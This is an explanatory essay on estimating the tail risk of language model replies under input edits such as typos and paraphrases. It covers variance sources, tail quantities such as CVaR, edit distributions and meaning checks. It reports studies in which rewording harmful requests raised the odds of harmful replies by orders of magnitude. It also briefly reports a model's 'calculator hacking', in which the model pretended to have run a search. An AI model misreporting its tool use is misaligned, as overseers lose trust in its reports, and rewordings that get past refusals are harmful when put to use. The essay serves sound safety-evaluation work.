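# Estimating a language model's tail risk over input edits from a limited number of samples

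## Why the worst case over input edits has to be estimated

A language model takes in text and produces a reply one fragment at a time. People making the same request may misspell words, reorder clauses, paste in stray formatting or switch languages halfway. Most of these changes shouldn't affect the reply, but they can, and occasionally they turn a refusal into usable instructions for causing harm. Researchers call this dependence on exact wording prompt sensitivity. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) traces it in small models to the network's internal processing, which moves prompts with the same meaning apart, whereas an image classifier would move similar inputs together.

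A safety evaluator wants to know how bad a model's replies get across all the wordings that users might send. Nobody can test every wording, so the evaluator tests some and infers how the model would reply to the rest. Tail-risk estimation applies this inference to the small share of wordings that produce the worst replies, which can easily go unnoticed in an average over all wordings.

### Edits, scores and judges

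An edit is a version of an input, changed in a way that should not affect what counts as a good answer. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) give a workable test in *Brittlebench*, a framework for measuring fragility to such changes. A change qualifies if it leaves the expected answer the same and removes nothing a reader would need to reach it. Typos, extra spaces, padding characters and paraphrases can all qualify. The edit distribution gives the probability of each edit when the evaluator draws one at random.

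To rank replies, the evaluator needs a severity score, which is higher for worse replies. The judge that assigns the score can be a person, a classifier or a second language model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a classifier that returns 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted a reply as harmful if it scored at least 0.75. Some scores require no judgment. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) studied runaway replies by counting how many fragments of text the model produced. Once the evaluator sets a threshold, the exceedance probability is the chance that a randomly drawn edit produces a reply that scores at or above it.

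Each score requires at least one model response, and the budget is the total number of responses the evaluator can collect. A budget of 1,000 could be used to try 1,000 edits once each or 10 edits 100 times each. These are very different experiments, because scores vary both between edits and between responses to the same edit.

### Which edit, and which response

Both the edit and the response can vary. The response varies because a model ordinarily picks each next fragment of text at random, in proportion to its probability, so the same wording sent twice can produce different replies. A setting called temperature controls how random these choices are. At temperature 0, the model takes the most probable fragment each time.

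Response variation alone can be large. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. When the model always took the most probable fragment, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful reply. After 10,000 replies per request at temperature 1, 74.0% had drawn at least one, and not a word of any request had changed. At the other extreme, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, repeated 370 harmful requests five times at temperature 0 on two models. For one of them, 98% of the repeats differed in their text, yet the judge's verdict on whether a reply was unsafe never flipped for either model. (Five repeats would rarely expose a one-in-a-thousand failure in any case.)

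The two sources add up in a simple way. Write $S$ for the severity score of a response and $e$ for the edit that produced it. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \mathrm{Var}_e\big(\mathbb{E}[S \mid e]\big) + \mathbb{E}_e\big[\mathrm{Var}(S \mid e)\big].$$

The first term measures how much the average severity varies between edits. The second measures how much severity varies among responses to the same edit, averaged over edits. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies the same identity to benchmark questions, splitting the total noise in a score into noise from the choice of questions and noise from sampling the model's responses.

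An evaluator who takes one response per edit can't separate the variance due to edits from the variance due to random sampling. Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of the variance in a model's correctness to edits, but they ran each edited question only once, so they treat that figure as an upper bound on what the edits contribute. Separating the two sources requires a design like that of *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), which pairs 10 random repeats of one fixed wording with 30 wordings at temperature 0. The relative size of the two sources also depends on what the judge scores. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the prompt accounts for 36% of the variance in the originality of the output and repeated sampling for 11%. For the amount of output, the prompt accounts for 4% and repeated sampling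 for 34%.

### Why nobody can try every edit

If each word in a 20-word request has four interchangeable wordings, counting the original, the request has $4^{20}$ versions, or about 1.1 trillion. Generating one response per version at 1,000 responses a second would take about 35 years. For a 30-word request, it would take about 37 million years. Neither figure includes typos or changes to word order and formatting.

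In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) counted the versions of film reviews that a fairly strict list of word swaps allows and found a median of $10^{31}$ per review. To avoid testing each version, they computed how ranges of possible values pass through the network layer by layer, which gives a guaranteed upper bound on the loss from the worst combination of swaps. Models they trained using this method classified 75% of film reviews correctly under adversarially chosen swaps, against 8% for a normally trained model. But these were small classifiers, and the calculation needs the network's weights, so an evaluator who can only send requests to a commercial model and read the replies can't use it. Even with the weights, the guarantee covers only the listed swaps.

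An evaluator could instead search for bad edits, as attackers do. A successful search proves that a bad edit exists, but it doesn't show whether such edits make up one wording in ten or one in a billion, because, as Eshra and colleagues point out, the search works by moving away from the distribution that would give the failures a probability. That difference matters a great deal to a developer deciding whether to release a model to a billion people.

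### What edits do to current models

The newest models are still sensitive to wording. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to be right on four tries at each of the four variants, 16 responses in all, the same five averaged 86%.

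The stricter score is the chance that four responses drawn from the six for each variant are all correct, multiplied across the four variants. A single wrong answer among a family's 24 responses therefore cuts that family's score to a third, which widens small gaps between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 on the stricter score.

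If every response had failed independently at the five models' average rate, about 3%, the models would have passed all 16 only 60% of the time, not 86%. So the failures must cluster, and they cluster more on particular variants than on particular tasks. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four variants. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Averaged over models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries and half from questions it got wrong on only some of them.

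The figure does not estimate how often models fail in everyday use, though, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions and variants that had already caused at least one model in a calibration panel to fail. Some variants change the correct answer as well as the wording, so they resemble edits in the sense used here but do not strictly qualify.

Zhou and colleagues varied the meaning less. They gave five models 370 harmful requests in five forms each: the standard wording, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages and an indirect question. The average rate of unsafe replies changed little between forms, and most of the significant changes were decreases. Yet between 5% and 13% of requests, depending on the model, got a safe reply in the standard wording and an unsafe one in at least one other form. The study used older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro,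 and the same translation software produced three of the four rewordings, so the size of the effect may be different for newer models or other rewordings.

The pattern is consistent with an average that stays stable under paraphrasing. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports tests of four models on 262 paraphrased dilemmas, such as a choice between an unframed watercolor and a dog in a waterproof coat when rain begins, and finds no statistically reliable shift in how often, on average, the models put the living subject first. Responses to individual requests can shift in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged, so a stable average is little evidence that the tail risk is low.

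Angell and colleagues found that rewording a harmful request can change the estimated probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. They used xAI's Grok-3 to write 25 non-adversarial rewrites of each of 309 harmful requests, with the sort of variation that arises when different users ask for the same thing. Many of the probabilities were too small to measure by repeated sampling, so they drew responses from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model being tested and reweighted them. For a request about spreading prejudice against foreigners, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated harm probability of about one in a million. The estimate was 0.19 for the worst of the 25 rewrites, which differed mainly in its stiffer phrasing.

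The largest of 25 noisy estimates will tend to be too large, so the comparison needs a check. For 100 of the requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 ordinary responses each to the original and its worst rewrite. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The effect is clearly real in these three small models, but it is a little less clear how much of it is due to wording. The rewrites are mostly faithful, but at least one, of a request about a dishonest refund claim, drops the user's admission of trickery, and answering that milder version more readily is arguably correct behavior. Angell and colleagues also use the estimates to forecast the worst case among requests not yet seen.

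### Estimators and their errors

An estimator is a rule for turning a sample into a guess at an unknown quantity. A simple example shows how such rules go wrong. Suppose a request has five equally likely edits and the model always gives the same response to the same edit. Four edits score 0 and one scores 1, so the true share of bad edits is 0.2. The evaluator does not know this share and can draw only two edits, with replacement.

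The obvious rule is to report the share of bad edits in the sample. It gives 0 in 64% of cases, 0.5 in 32% and 1 in 4%. Bias is the average guess minus the true value, and this rule has none because its guesses average 0.2, the true value. But any single guess is poor. The variance, which is the average squared distance of a guess from the average guess, is 0.08. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.28, which is larger than the value being estimated. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws, so going from 2 draws to 100 reduces it only about sevenfold, to 0.04.

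Suppose the evaluator now uses the worst score in the sample to estimate the worst score overall, which is 1. Two draws include the bad edit 36% of the time, so the average estimate is 0.36 and the bias is −0.64. This method can never overestimate the worst score. More draws quickly reduce the bias when there are five edits, but not when there are a trillion. If one version in a million of the 20-word request is bad, about 1.1 million bad versions exist, and a sample of 100 will miss all of them 9,999 times out of 10,000.

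The bias of an estimate also depends on what it is meant to estimate. In Zhou and colleagues' data, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied unsafely with 14.9% of requests in their standard wording. That figure overestimates the average rate over the five forms, which was 10.2%, and greatly underestimates the share of requests the model complied with unsafely in at least one form, which was 27.8%.

An evaluator therefore has to choose the quantity to estimate first. The evaluator should then fix the edits and their distribution before looking at any responses, because a 5% failure rate is meaningful only relative to a specified distribution. Sampling comes next, but a limited sample may contain no rare failures. With $N$ independent draws and an exceedance probability of $p$, the expected number of failures is $Np$, so 1,000 draws at one in 10,000 will usually contain none. The evaluator then has to reduce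 the error without drawing more samples, and finally check the result against responses that weren't used to produce it.

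## Which tail quantity to estimate

The verdict on a model depends heavily on which quantity we choose to estimate. Suppose a request has 20 equally likely edits and the model always gives the same response to the same edit, so each edit has one severity score. Sixteen edits have a score of 0, and the other four have scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The mean severity is 1.7/20 = 0.085, which looks reassuring.

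The score of a randomly drawn edit is $S$, the score of a particular edit $e$ is $s(e)$, the threshold is $\tau$, and the tail fraction is $\alpha$, set here to 10%.

| Quantity | Definition | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $\max_e s(e)$ over all edits that can occur | 0.9 | How bad is the worst edit? |
| Exceedance probability | $P(S \ge \tau)$ | 10% at $\tau = 0.5$ | How often does an edit score $\tau$ or more? |
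| Quantile | $q_\alpha = \min\{x : P(S \le x) \ge 1-\alpha\}$ | 0.2 | What score do all but the worst $\alpha$ of edits stay within? |
| Tail mean | $\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_u \, du$ | 0.70 | How bad are the worst $\alpha$ of edits on average? |
| Truncated mean | $\int_0^\alpha q_u \, du$ | 0.07 | How much of the overall mean comes from the worst $\alpha$ of edits? |

The exceedance probability is the share of edits whose score reaches a threshold chosen by the evaluator. The evaluator can instead choose the share and estimate the score that this share of edits reaches, which is the quantile. Both can be read from the same curve, which shows the share of edits that reach each score.

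With 20 edits, both integrals reduce to sums. The tail mean is the average severity of the worst 10% of edits, which is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.70. The truncated mean is the sum of the same two scores divided by 20, which is 0.07. These two edits therefore contribute 0.07 of the 0.085 average severity, or 82%, and repairing both would lower the average by 0.07. Over a million uses, the expected total severity is 85,000, of which 70,000 comes from those two edits. But the truncated mean shrinks towards zero as $\alpha$ does, so a small value is not evidence of a mild tail.

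All of these except the maximum depend on how likely each edit is. If the 0.9 edit came up once in 20 million draws instead of once in 20, the maximum would still be 0.9, but the edit would hardly affect the other quantities. Eshra and colleagues estimated exceedance probabilities for runaway replies and found that they varied substantially with both the prompt distribution and the model.

### Ties and boundaries

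The 0.9 quantile is 0.2 because exactly 90% of the edits score 0.2 or less. The worst 10% are two edits that score 0.5 and 0.9, so any number between 0.2 and 0.5 also separates them from the rest. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, distinguish a lower quantile, the smallest $x$ for which $P(S \le x)$ is at least 0.9, from an upper quantile, the smallest for which it is more than 0.9. The lower quantile here is 0.2 and the upper is 0.5. Common statistics software interpolates by default and returns 0.23. More data doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the sample quantile keeps switching between 0.2 and 0.5 as the sample grows.

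The tail mean doesn't have this problem. Acerbi and Tasche wrote for finance, where low values are the bad ones. With the direction reversed, their formula is

$$\text{tail mean} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big( \mathbb{E}\big[S \, \mathbf{1}\{S > q\}\big] + q\,\big(\alpha - P(S > q)\big) \Big).$$

The first term collects the edits that score worse than $q$ (the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for those edits and 0 for the rest). The second adds just enough of the edits at $q$ to bring the share of edits included up to $\alpha$. With $q = 0.2$ the formula gives (0.07 + 0)/0.1 = 0.70, and with $q = 0.5$ it gives (0.045 + 0.025)/0.1 = 0.70.

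A popular shortcut averages every edit that scores at or above the quantile. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) write their tail metric this way in *SHARP*, a framework for measuring social harms in language models. On the 20 edits, with the lower quantile, the shortcut averages 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and gives 0.533 instead of 0.70. The difference is probably tiny for *SHARP*'s 901 prompts and finely graded scores, but ties can make it large. The worst 25% of the 20 edits are the four with positive scores and one that scores 0, and their mean is 0.34. The quantile at this level is 0 under either convention. Because no edit scores below 0, the shortcut averages all 20 and returns 0.085, the ordinary mean. A judge with only a few possible scores, such as the five-level classifier that Angell and colleagues used, will often produce ties like this.

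### One quantity, several names

Most of the vocabulary comes from finance, where a quantile of losses is called value at risk and the tail mean is called conditional value at risk (CVaR) or expected shortfall. Acerbi and Tasche proved that CVaR and expected shortfall are the same. Abhishek and colleagues' "CVaR95" is the mean of the worst 5%, which other papers label with $\alpha = 0.05$. Papers also differ in which tail they average. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) averages the lowest outcomes because it scores responses by reward rather than loss.

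The term "truncated mean" has nearly opposite uses. *Robustness and Generalization* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) defines it as the "contribution to the expectation" of the leftmost fraction of a distribution, which for losses means the smallest ones. For ten equally likely losses $c_1 < \dots < c_{10}$, the paper's 0.63-truncated mean is $0.1(c_1 + \dots + c_6 + 0.3c_7)$. (The paper's general formula gives the last term ten times too much weight in this case, so the example is the better guide.) Xu and Mannor wanted a measure that outliers would not dominate. A safety evaluator is interested in the outliers and so takes the rightmost fraction instead. The contributions of the two parts add up to the mean, with the mildest 90% of the 20 edits contributing 0.015 and the worst 10% contributing 0.07.

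Other statisticians use the term for an estimator of the ordinary mean. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) describes a "trimmed-mean (or truncated-mean)" estimator that discards the largest and smallest observations and averages the rest. Discarding the two largest and two smallest of the 20 values leaves an average of 0.019. Here, trimming removes the only two edits that matter much, though it is sensible when extreme values are likely to be errors.

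### Most edits, or all of them?

Much of the case for looking at something milder than the maximum comes from research on image classifiers. Developers can train a classifier against the worst small change to each image, but this usually makes it less accurate on unchanged images. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, argue that a few rare changes are responsible for most of that cost. They ask for robustness "to most rather than to all" changes. For a tolerance $\rho$, they replace the maximum with the smallest number that the loss exceeds on no more than a share $\rho$ of the changes, which is a quantile. (They define it twice, and on the 20 edits at $\rho = 10\%$ one definition gives 0.2 and the other 0.5.)

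They support the argument with theory and experiment. In a simple model with two bell-shaped classes of data in $d$ dimensions, the accuracy lost by requiring robustness shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$ for any fixed positive tolerance, but doesn't shrink when the tolerance is zero. Ignoring even a tiny share of changes can therefore make a hard problem easy, at least in that model.

Their experiments also contain the best evidence for the other side. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their classifier labeled 93.8% of unchanged images correctly, and for 88.6% of images it stayed correct under at least 99% of random changes. When an adversary searched for a change that would fool it, it was right on only 0.7% of images. A classifier that they trained against an adversary in the usual way scored 84.4%, 82.3% and 47.1% on the same three measures, so it was less robust to random changes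 but much more robust to adversarial ones.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) argues for estimating the maximum. An attacker doesn't draw from the evaluator's distribution, so a low probability of a bad edit under that distribution offers little protection. The paper also argues that the worst case is informative even when there is no attacker. Random tests can easily miss a very rare failure, but if a strong adversary tries hard to cause one and can't, that is good evidence that it won't happen by chance.

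With enough use, ordinary users can also come across the excluded edits. If 1% of edits are bad and each use draws an edit independently, 100 uses will include a bad one 63% of the time and 1,000 uses will almost always include one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on this growth in risk with the number of uses. A model can pass a test of a thousand queries and still fail after release, because it then receives billions.

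These replies rule out any fixed tolerance chosen without considering how the model will be used, but they don't make the maximum a good quantity to estimate. Failing to find a bad edit is weak evidence unless the search was thorough, and finding one gives only a lower bound on the maximum. The maximum may also be too easy to reach. Llama-3.1-8B eventually gave harmful responses to most of Angell and colleagues' requests without any edits, so a maximum over both edits and responses would hardly distinguish it from a much worse model.

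The tail mean allows a range of compromises between the two camps. At $\alpha = 100\%$ it is the ordinary mean, and it rises to the maximum as $\alpha$ shrinks. On the 20 edits, it is 0.085 at 100%, 0.425 at 20%, 0.70 at 10% and 0.9 at 5%. It is never lower than the quantile at the same $\alpha$, so an upper bound on the tail mean also bounds the quantile. Robey and colleagues trained their classifier on the tail mean because it is the tightest upper bound on the quantile that standard optimization methods can handle well.

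### What each quantity leaves out

The maximum doesn't reflect how often large values occur. An exceedance probability does, but it doesn't measure how far past the threshold an edit goes. If the 0.9 edit fell to 0.5, the share at or above 0.5 would still be 10%. The threshold also matters, because raising it from 0.5 to 0.51 halves the share.

The quantile doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes beyond it are. Both of the worst edits could rise to 1.0 and the lower quantile would stay at 0.2. *Adjusted Expected Shortfall* (Burzoni, Munari and Wang, 2020) calls value at risk, the quantile used in finance, "completely blind" to losses beyond the chosen level. It reports that this was the main reason the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, moved from a 99% quantile to a 97.5% tail mean for market risk.

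But a tail mean is still an average, so it can hide a single very bad edit. Suppose that among the worst 50 of 1,000 edits, one scores 1.0 and the other 49 score 0.1. The tail mean at 5% is 0.118, the same as if all 50 scored 0.118. Burzoni and colleagues give an example with two bell-shaped distributions of losses, one centered on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.125 and the other centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The worst 1% of losses averages about 1.33 for both, but the worst 0.25% averages about 1.39 for the first and 1.55 for the second. They propose limiting the tail mean at several levels at once. For the 1,000 edits, adding the tail mean at 0.1% would reveal the catastrophic edit, because at that level the tail mean is just the worst edit's score.

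Tail means also depend on the numerical scale of the scores, whereas quantiles and exceedance probabilities largely don't. Averaging scores assumes that the differences between them are meaningful, but a judge's scores may be reliable only for ranking responses. Abhishek and colleagues computed the mean of the worst 5% of prompts on two scales, a harm score between 0 and 1 and a logarithmic version that keeps the prompts in the same order. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro looks slightly worse than Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on the first scale (0.971 against 0.967) but slightly better on the second (3.868 against 3.895). The gaps are small enough to be noise, but a quantile taken from the data without interpolation would have ranked the models the same way on both scales.

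In the same study, ranking the 11 models by tail mean instead of mean swaps only one pair, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Abhishek and colleagues argue that averages hide large differences in worst-case behavior. The mean also varies more between the models than the tail mean does, about 14-fold compared with fivefold. The study used a set of different prompts, not edits of one request, and its models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the mean may work nearly as well as the tail mean for ranking models, while the tail matters more for deciding whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

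### Matching the quantity to the use

Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, assigns worst-case measures to security, where someone is trying to cause a failure, and failure probabilities to reliability in ordinary use, where keeping the risk below an acceptable level is enough. That seems right as a starting point, although a public chatbot has both adversarial and ordinary users and so needs both measures.

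In ordinary use, the choice of tail quantity should depend on the kind of harm. An exceedance probability fits when a threshold has an agreed meaning, such as whether a reply contains working instructions for a weapon. The tail mean is better when severity is graded and the worst replies differ a lot. The truncated mean suits harm that accumulates over many uses, like wasted computation, because it shows how much of the total an evaluator could remove by fixing the tail. A quantile is mainly useful for a promise of the form "99% of wordings stay within this score".

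To compare a new version of a model with an old one, the evaluator can measure the change in severity on each edit and take the tail mean of those changes. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026) does this for decision rules written by language models. If the new version is better on average even in the 5% of cases where it compares worst with the old one, it must also be better on average over all cases.

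The remaining choice is the tail fraction $\alpha$, which should depend on how many times people will use the model in the way being tested. For $n$ expected uses, Jones and colleagues look at the worst $1/n$ of queries, which means the 99th percentile for 100 queries and the 99.99th for 10,000. Abhishek and colleagues and *Robustness Starts with the Objective* both use a tail fraction of 5%, which by that rule corresponds to only 20 uses. Here $n$ counts only this request and ones like it, so it may be far smaller than the model's total traffic.

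Even $\alpha = 1/n$ is too large to be cautious, because there is about a 63% chance that at least one of $n$ independent uses falls in the worst $1/n$. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance that no use falls in the ignored part of the tail needs $\alpha \approx 0.05/n$, or one in 200,000 for a request that people will make 10,000 times. Plain sampling can rarely estimate so small a fraction, so a practical report would give the tail mean at 5% or 1%, where the sample contains enough edits to average, and a separate estimate for the smaller fraction.

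If responses vary at random, a low maximum over edits can also be misleading, because the risk adds up over many uses. Jones and colleagues score each query by the probability that a response to it shows the bad behavior. If that probability is 0.0001 for every edit, then the maximum, the quantile and the tail mean are all 0.0001. But the chance of at least one bad response in $n$ uses, which they call the aggregate risk, is $1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n$, or about 63% after 10,000 uses.

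## Defining the edits and how likely each one is

Other evaluators can reproduce a failure rate only if they can draw the same edits in the same proportions. Researchers usually write their own code to make edits, so two studies that both report a result for "typos" may have tested different edits (Tran, 2026). Tran's software library, *perturber*, provides 68 standardized edits.

### Families of edits

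| Family | Can an evaluator list every edit? | Can an evaluator draw them uniformly? |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting and templates | Usually | Yes |
| Typos and character noise | Only for one or two changes | Yes, with some care |
| Synonym swaps | Only for short texts | Yes, by choosing a synonym for each word separately |
| Parameterized questions | If the ranges are small | Yes |
| Paraphrases written by a model | No | No, a model has to generate them |

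Formatting edits are the easiest family to handle. A template with five separators, four heading styles, three list markers and two casings has 120 versions, so an evaluator can test them all instead of estimating from a sample. *Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs* (Ackerman, Ibraheem and colleagues, 2025) separates deterministic edits from probabilistic ones. Capitalizing every variable name has one possible result, but capitalizing names at random has many, so the evaluator has to sample them.

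A request of 100 letters has 2,500 versions with one letter replaced and about 2.5 billion with three replaced. There are too many to test them all, but it is easy to draw one at random. However, choosing each change with equal probability doesn't always make the resulting texts equally likely. Deleting a random letter from "hello" gives "helo" twice as often as "hell", because removing either "l" produces "helo". Real typos aren't uniform either, and Tran's library includes a separate edit that imitates keyboard slips and common misspellings.

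A parameterized question is a template with blanks for names and numbers. A program can fill in the blanks to produce many versions and compute the correct answer to each. Changing the numbers changes the answer, so the versions are not strictly edits, but the evaluator knows exactly how likely each one is.

With paraphrases, the evaluator usually doesn't know how likely each one is. That probability depends on the model that writes the paraphrase, the instructions and the temperature, and a commercial model may not return it. Sixteen of the edits in Tran's software rely on a model, and these are the ones the software can't reproduce exactly on a second run. Anyone who uses such edits should therefore publish the edited texts.

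### Neighborhoods and distances

A distance limit is another way to say which texts count. *Beyond Magic Words* (2025) defines the neighborhood of a prompt $x$ as

$$B(x, \rho) = \{x' : d(x, x') \le \rho\},$$

which is every text $x'$ whose distance $d$ from the original is at most $\rho$. The distance can be an edit distance, an embedding distance or simply a rule that a text belongs to a certain family of edits.

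Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. It takes little compute and is reproducible, but it is a poor guide to meaning. Changing "take 5 mg daily" to "take 5 g daily" removes one character and multiplies the dose by a thousand. The dose stays the same in "have five milligrams every day", even though most of the characters are different. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) makes the same point about programming tasks, where swapping a single unit can change what the program is supposed to do.

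To get an embedding distance, the evaluator uses a trained network to convert each text into a list of numbers and then compares the lists. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Tran checked both distances against a judge that decided whether each edit preserved the meaning. The judge's verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.57 with embedding similarity and −0.37 with edit distance. Tran calls edit distance nearly independent of the verdicts, though −0.37 seems too strong a correlation for that description. Embedding similarity tracks meaning better, but neither measure correlates strongly enough to replace a direct check, and embedding distances also depend on the network used. For that reason, Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, graded most edits by the share of characters that changed and checked their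 meaning separately.

Defining a neighborhood doesn't determine how likely its members are. Treating them all as equally likely strongly favors large edits. Of all the versions of a 100-letter request with up to three letters replaced, 99.9% have exactly three replaced. A uniform draw from the $4^{20}$ versions of a 20-word request replaces 15 words on average, which is probably more than most evaluators have in mind. Evaluators can avoid this by drawing the number of changes first and then the changes themselves.

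The evaluator should also record the actual size of each edit. Golsefid asked a model for edits at five levels of severity, then measured each edit and filed it under the level it had reached, so an edit requested at level 3 could be filed under level 2.

### Checking that the meaning is preserved

An edit that changes the question usually changes the right answer too, so a good reply can be scored as a failure. Such edits therefore gather in the tail, where a few can greatly distort the tail estimate. Suppose that 995 of 1,000 edits are valid, with an average severity of 0.05 and ten edits tied for worst at 0.2. The other five change the question, and each scores 1.0. Including them raises the mean only from 0.050 to 0.055, but it triples the tail mean at 1%, from 0.2 to 0.6.

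Six of the seven families of edits in Golsefid's study keep the answer to a school math problem the same. The seventh deliberately makes the problem unanswerable, so the right response is to say so. When the problem had an impossible premise, three of the four models responded appropriately only 7% to 8% of the time. Golsefid labeled these edits and scored them separately. If an ordinary test included edits like these by accident, they would dominate its tail.

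Generated edits do sometimes change the meaning of the input. Golsefid used automatic checks to test whether the numbers were unchanged and whether the new text still implied the original, and then had a model judge the meaning. This process rejected 1,200 of 5,673 candidates, or 21%. Romanou and colleagues found far fewer problems, with 99.8% of judged cases keeping all the crucial information, but they used GPT-4o both to write the paraphrases and to judge them. People also checked some of the edits. Even if only 0.2% of edits lose crucial information, those edits could make up a fifth of the worst 1%, or all of the worst 0.2%.

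Judges sometimes reject edits that keep the meaning and accept edits that change it. Tran's judge marked down swaps of letters for lookalike symbols that a person could still read, and it passed an edit that turned "What is the capital of France" into a question beginning "Why did the capital of France". It rated all of the formatting edits and 74% of the word-level edits as having the same meaning, but these rates are rough because Tran tested only six input texts.

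When people rate edits, the wording of the question matters. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) recommends asking whether the edit preserves the meaning, because earlier studies had often asked only whether the two texts were similar. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) asked crowdworkers whether the meaning was preserved and found that dictionary synonyms often had the wrong sense for the sentence. Substitutes that another model chose to fit the context could also change the meaning.

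Program code is an easier case, because the rules of the language can guarantee that two versions do the same thing. Ackerman and colleagues still had to watch for unintended changes, because some of their edits required converting the program to another layout and back, which could move line breaks unrelated to the edit.

An evaluator who can't check every edit should check the ones that produced the worst scores. If a share $v$ of all edits is invalid and the evaluator excludes only the invalid ones that failed, the failure rate comes out too low by a factor of $1 - v$, because the total still includes the invalid edits that passed. This error is trivial at $v = 5\%$. Whoever checks an edit should see the original and edited texts but not the model's reply, because an embarrassing failure could tempt them to reject the edit as invalid.

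### How the distribution changes the answer

Write $\pi(e)$ for the probability of edit $e$. If the model always gives the same response to the same edit, the exceedance probability is

$$p = \sum_e \pi(e)\,\mathbf{1}\{s(e) \ge \tau\},$$

so it depends as much on $\pi$ as on the model. If one edit in 10,000 fails and all are equally likely, the failure rate is 0.01%. If that edit happens to be a common way of typing the request and makes up 2% of real inputs, the rate in use is 2%, which is 200 times higher.

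If the evaluator knows that no edit is more than $M$ times as likely in use as in the test, then the rate in use is at most $M$ times the rate in the test. In this example $M = 200$, and the rate in use is exactly 200 times the test rate. But if users can write an edit that the test would never draw, no finite $M$ exists and the test rate puts no limit on the rate in use.

Eshra and colleagues measured how much the distribution matters in practice. They built prompts from random numbers rather than by editing real requests. For each prompt, they drew 200 random numbers and turned them into 40 points in the space where a small language model represents fragments of text. The fragments nearest to those points formed the prompt. Another small model has different fragments in different places, so switching models changes which prompts come up and how often.

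They report that this replacement changed estimated failure probabilities by up to two orders of magnitude. The largest gap in their main results was 59-fold, for Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2. Its estimated chance of producing at least 20,000 fragments was 0.545 when it supplied the fragments for its own test and 0.0093 when Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B supplied them. The same switch raised the estimate for Mistral-7B from 0.019 to 0.090. Less conspicuous settings, such as prompt length, also affect the estimates. When the prompts grew from 20 fragments to 80, the estimate for Qwen3-14B fell from 0.010 to 0.00086.

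Eshra and colleagues therefore call their figures "controlled reference measures" and say the figures don't estimate how often failures happen in deployment. The prompts are short strings of characters from several scripts with no clear request, which hardly anyone would send. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning ran past the limit on all 200 prompts drawn, though it clearly doesn't do that with every ordinary question. The method provides a fixed set of conditions that anyone can reproduce and apply to several models.

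This makes comparisons fair, but the results can still depend on the conditions. With prompts built from Qwen3-0.6B, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B had similar chances of falling into severe repetition, 5.7% and 5.0%. With prompts built from Qwen2.5-0.5B, the chances were 0.61% and 0.09%, a sevenfold difference. Eshra and colleagues argue that a well-aligned model should keep severe behavior rare under every such distribution. This standard is reasonable for wasted computation, because anyone can send garbled text, but it is less relevant to harms that require an intelligible request.

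### Distributions based on real use

To estimate what users will experience, the evaluator needs inputs like theirs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The share of replies that show each kind is the forecast of how often it will occur after release, when the same graders measure the real rates.

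The forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, but some were much worse. For GPT-5.4, the method predicted that 1.7 replies in 100,000 would involve "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The real figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live system. If the simulation had matched the live system perfectly, using older conversations would have caused at most about a 2.5-fold error. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they were better for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by at least half.

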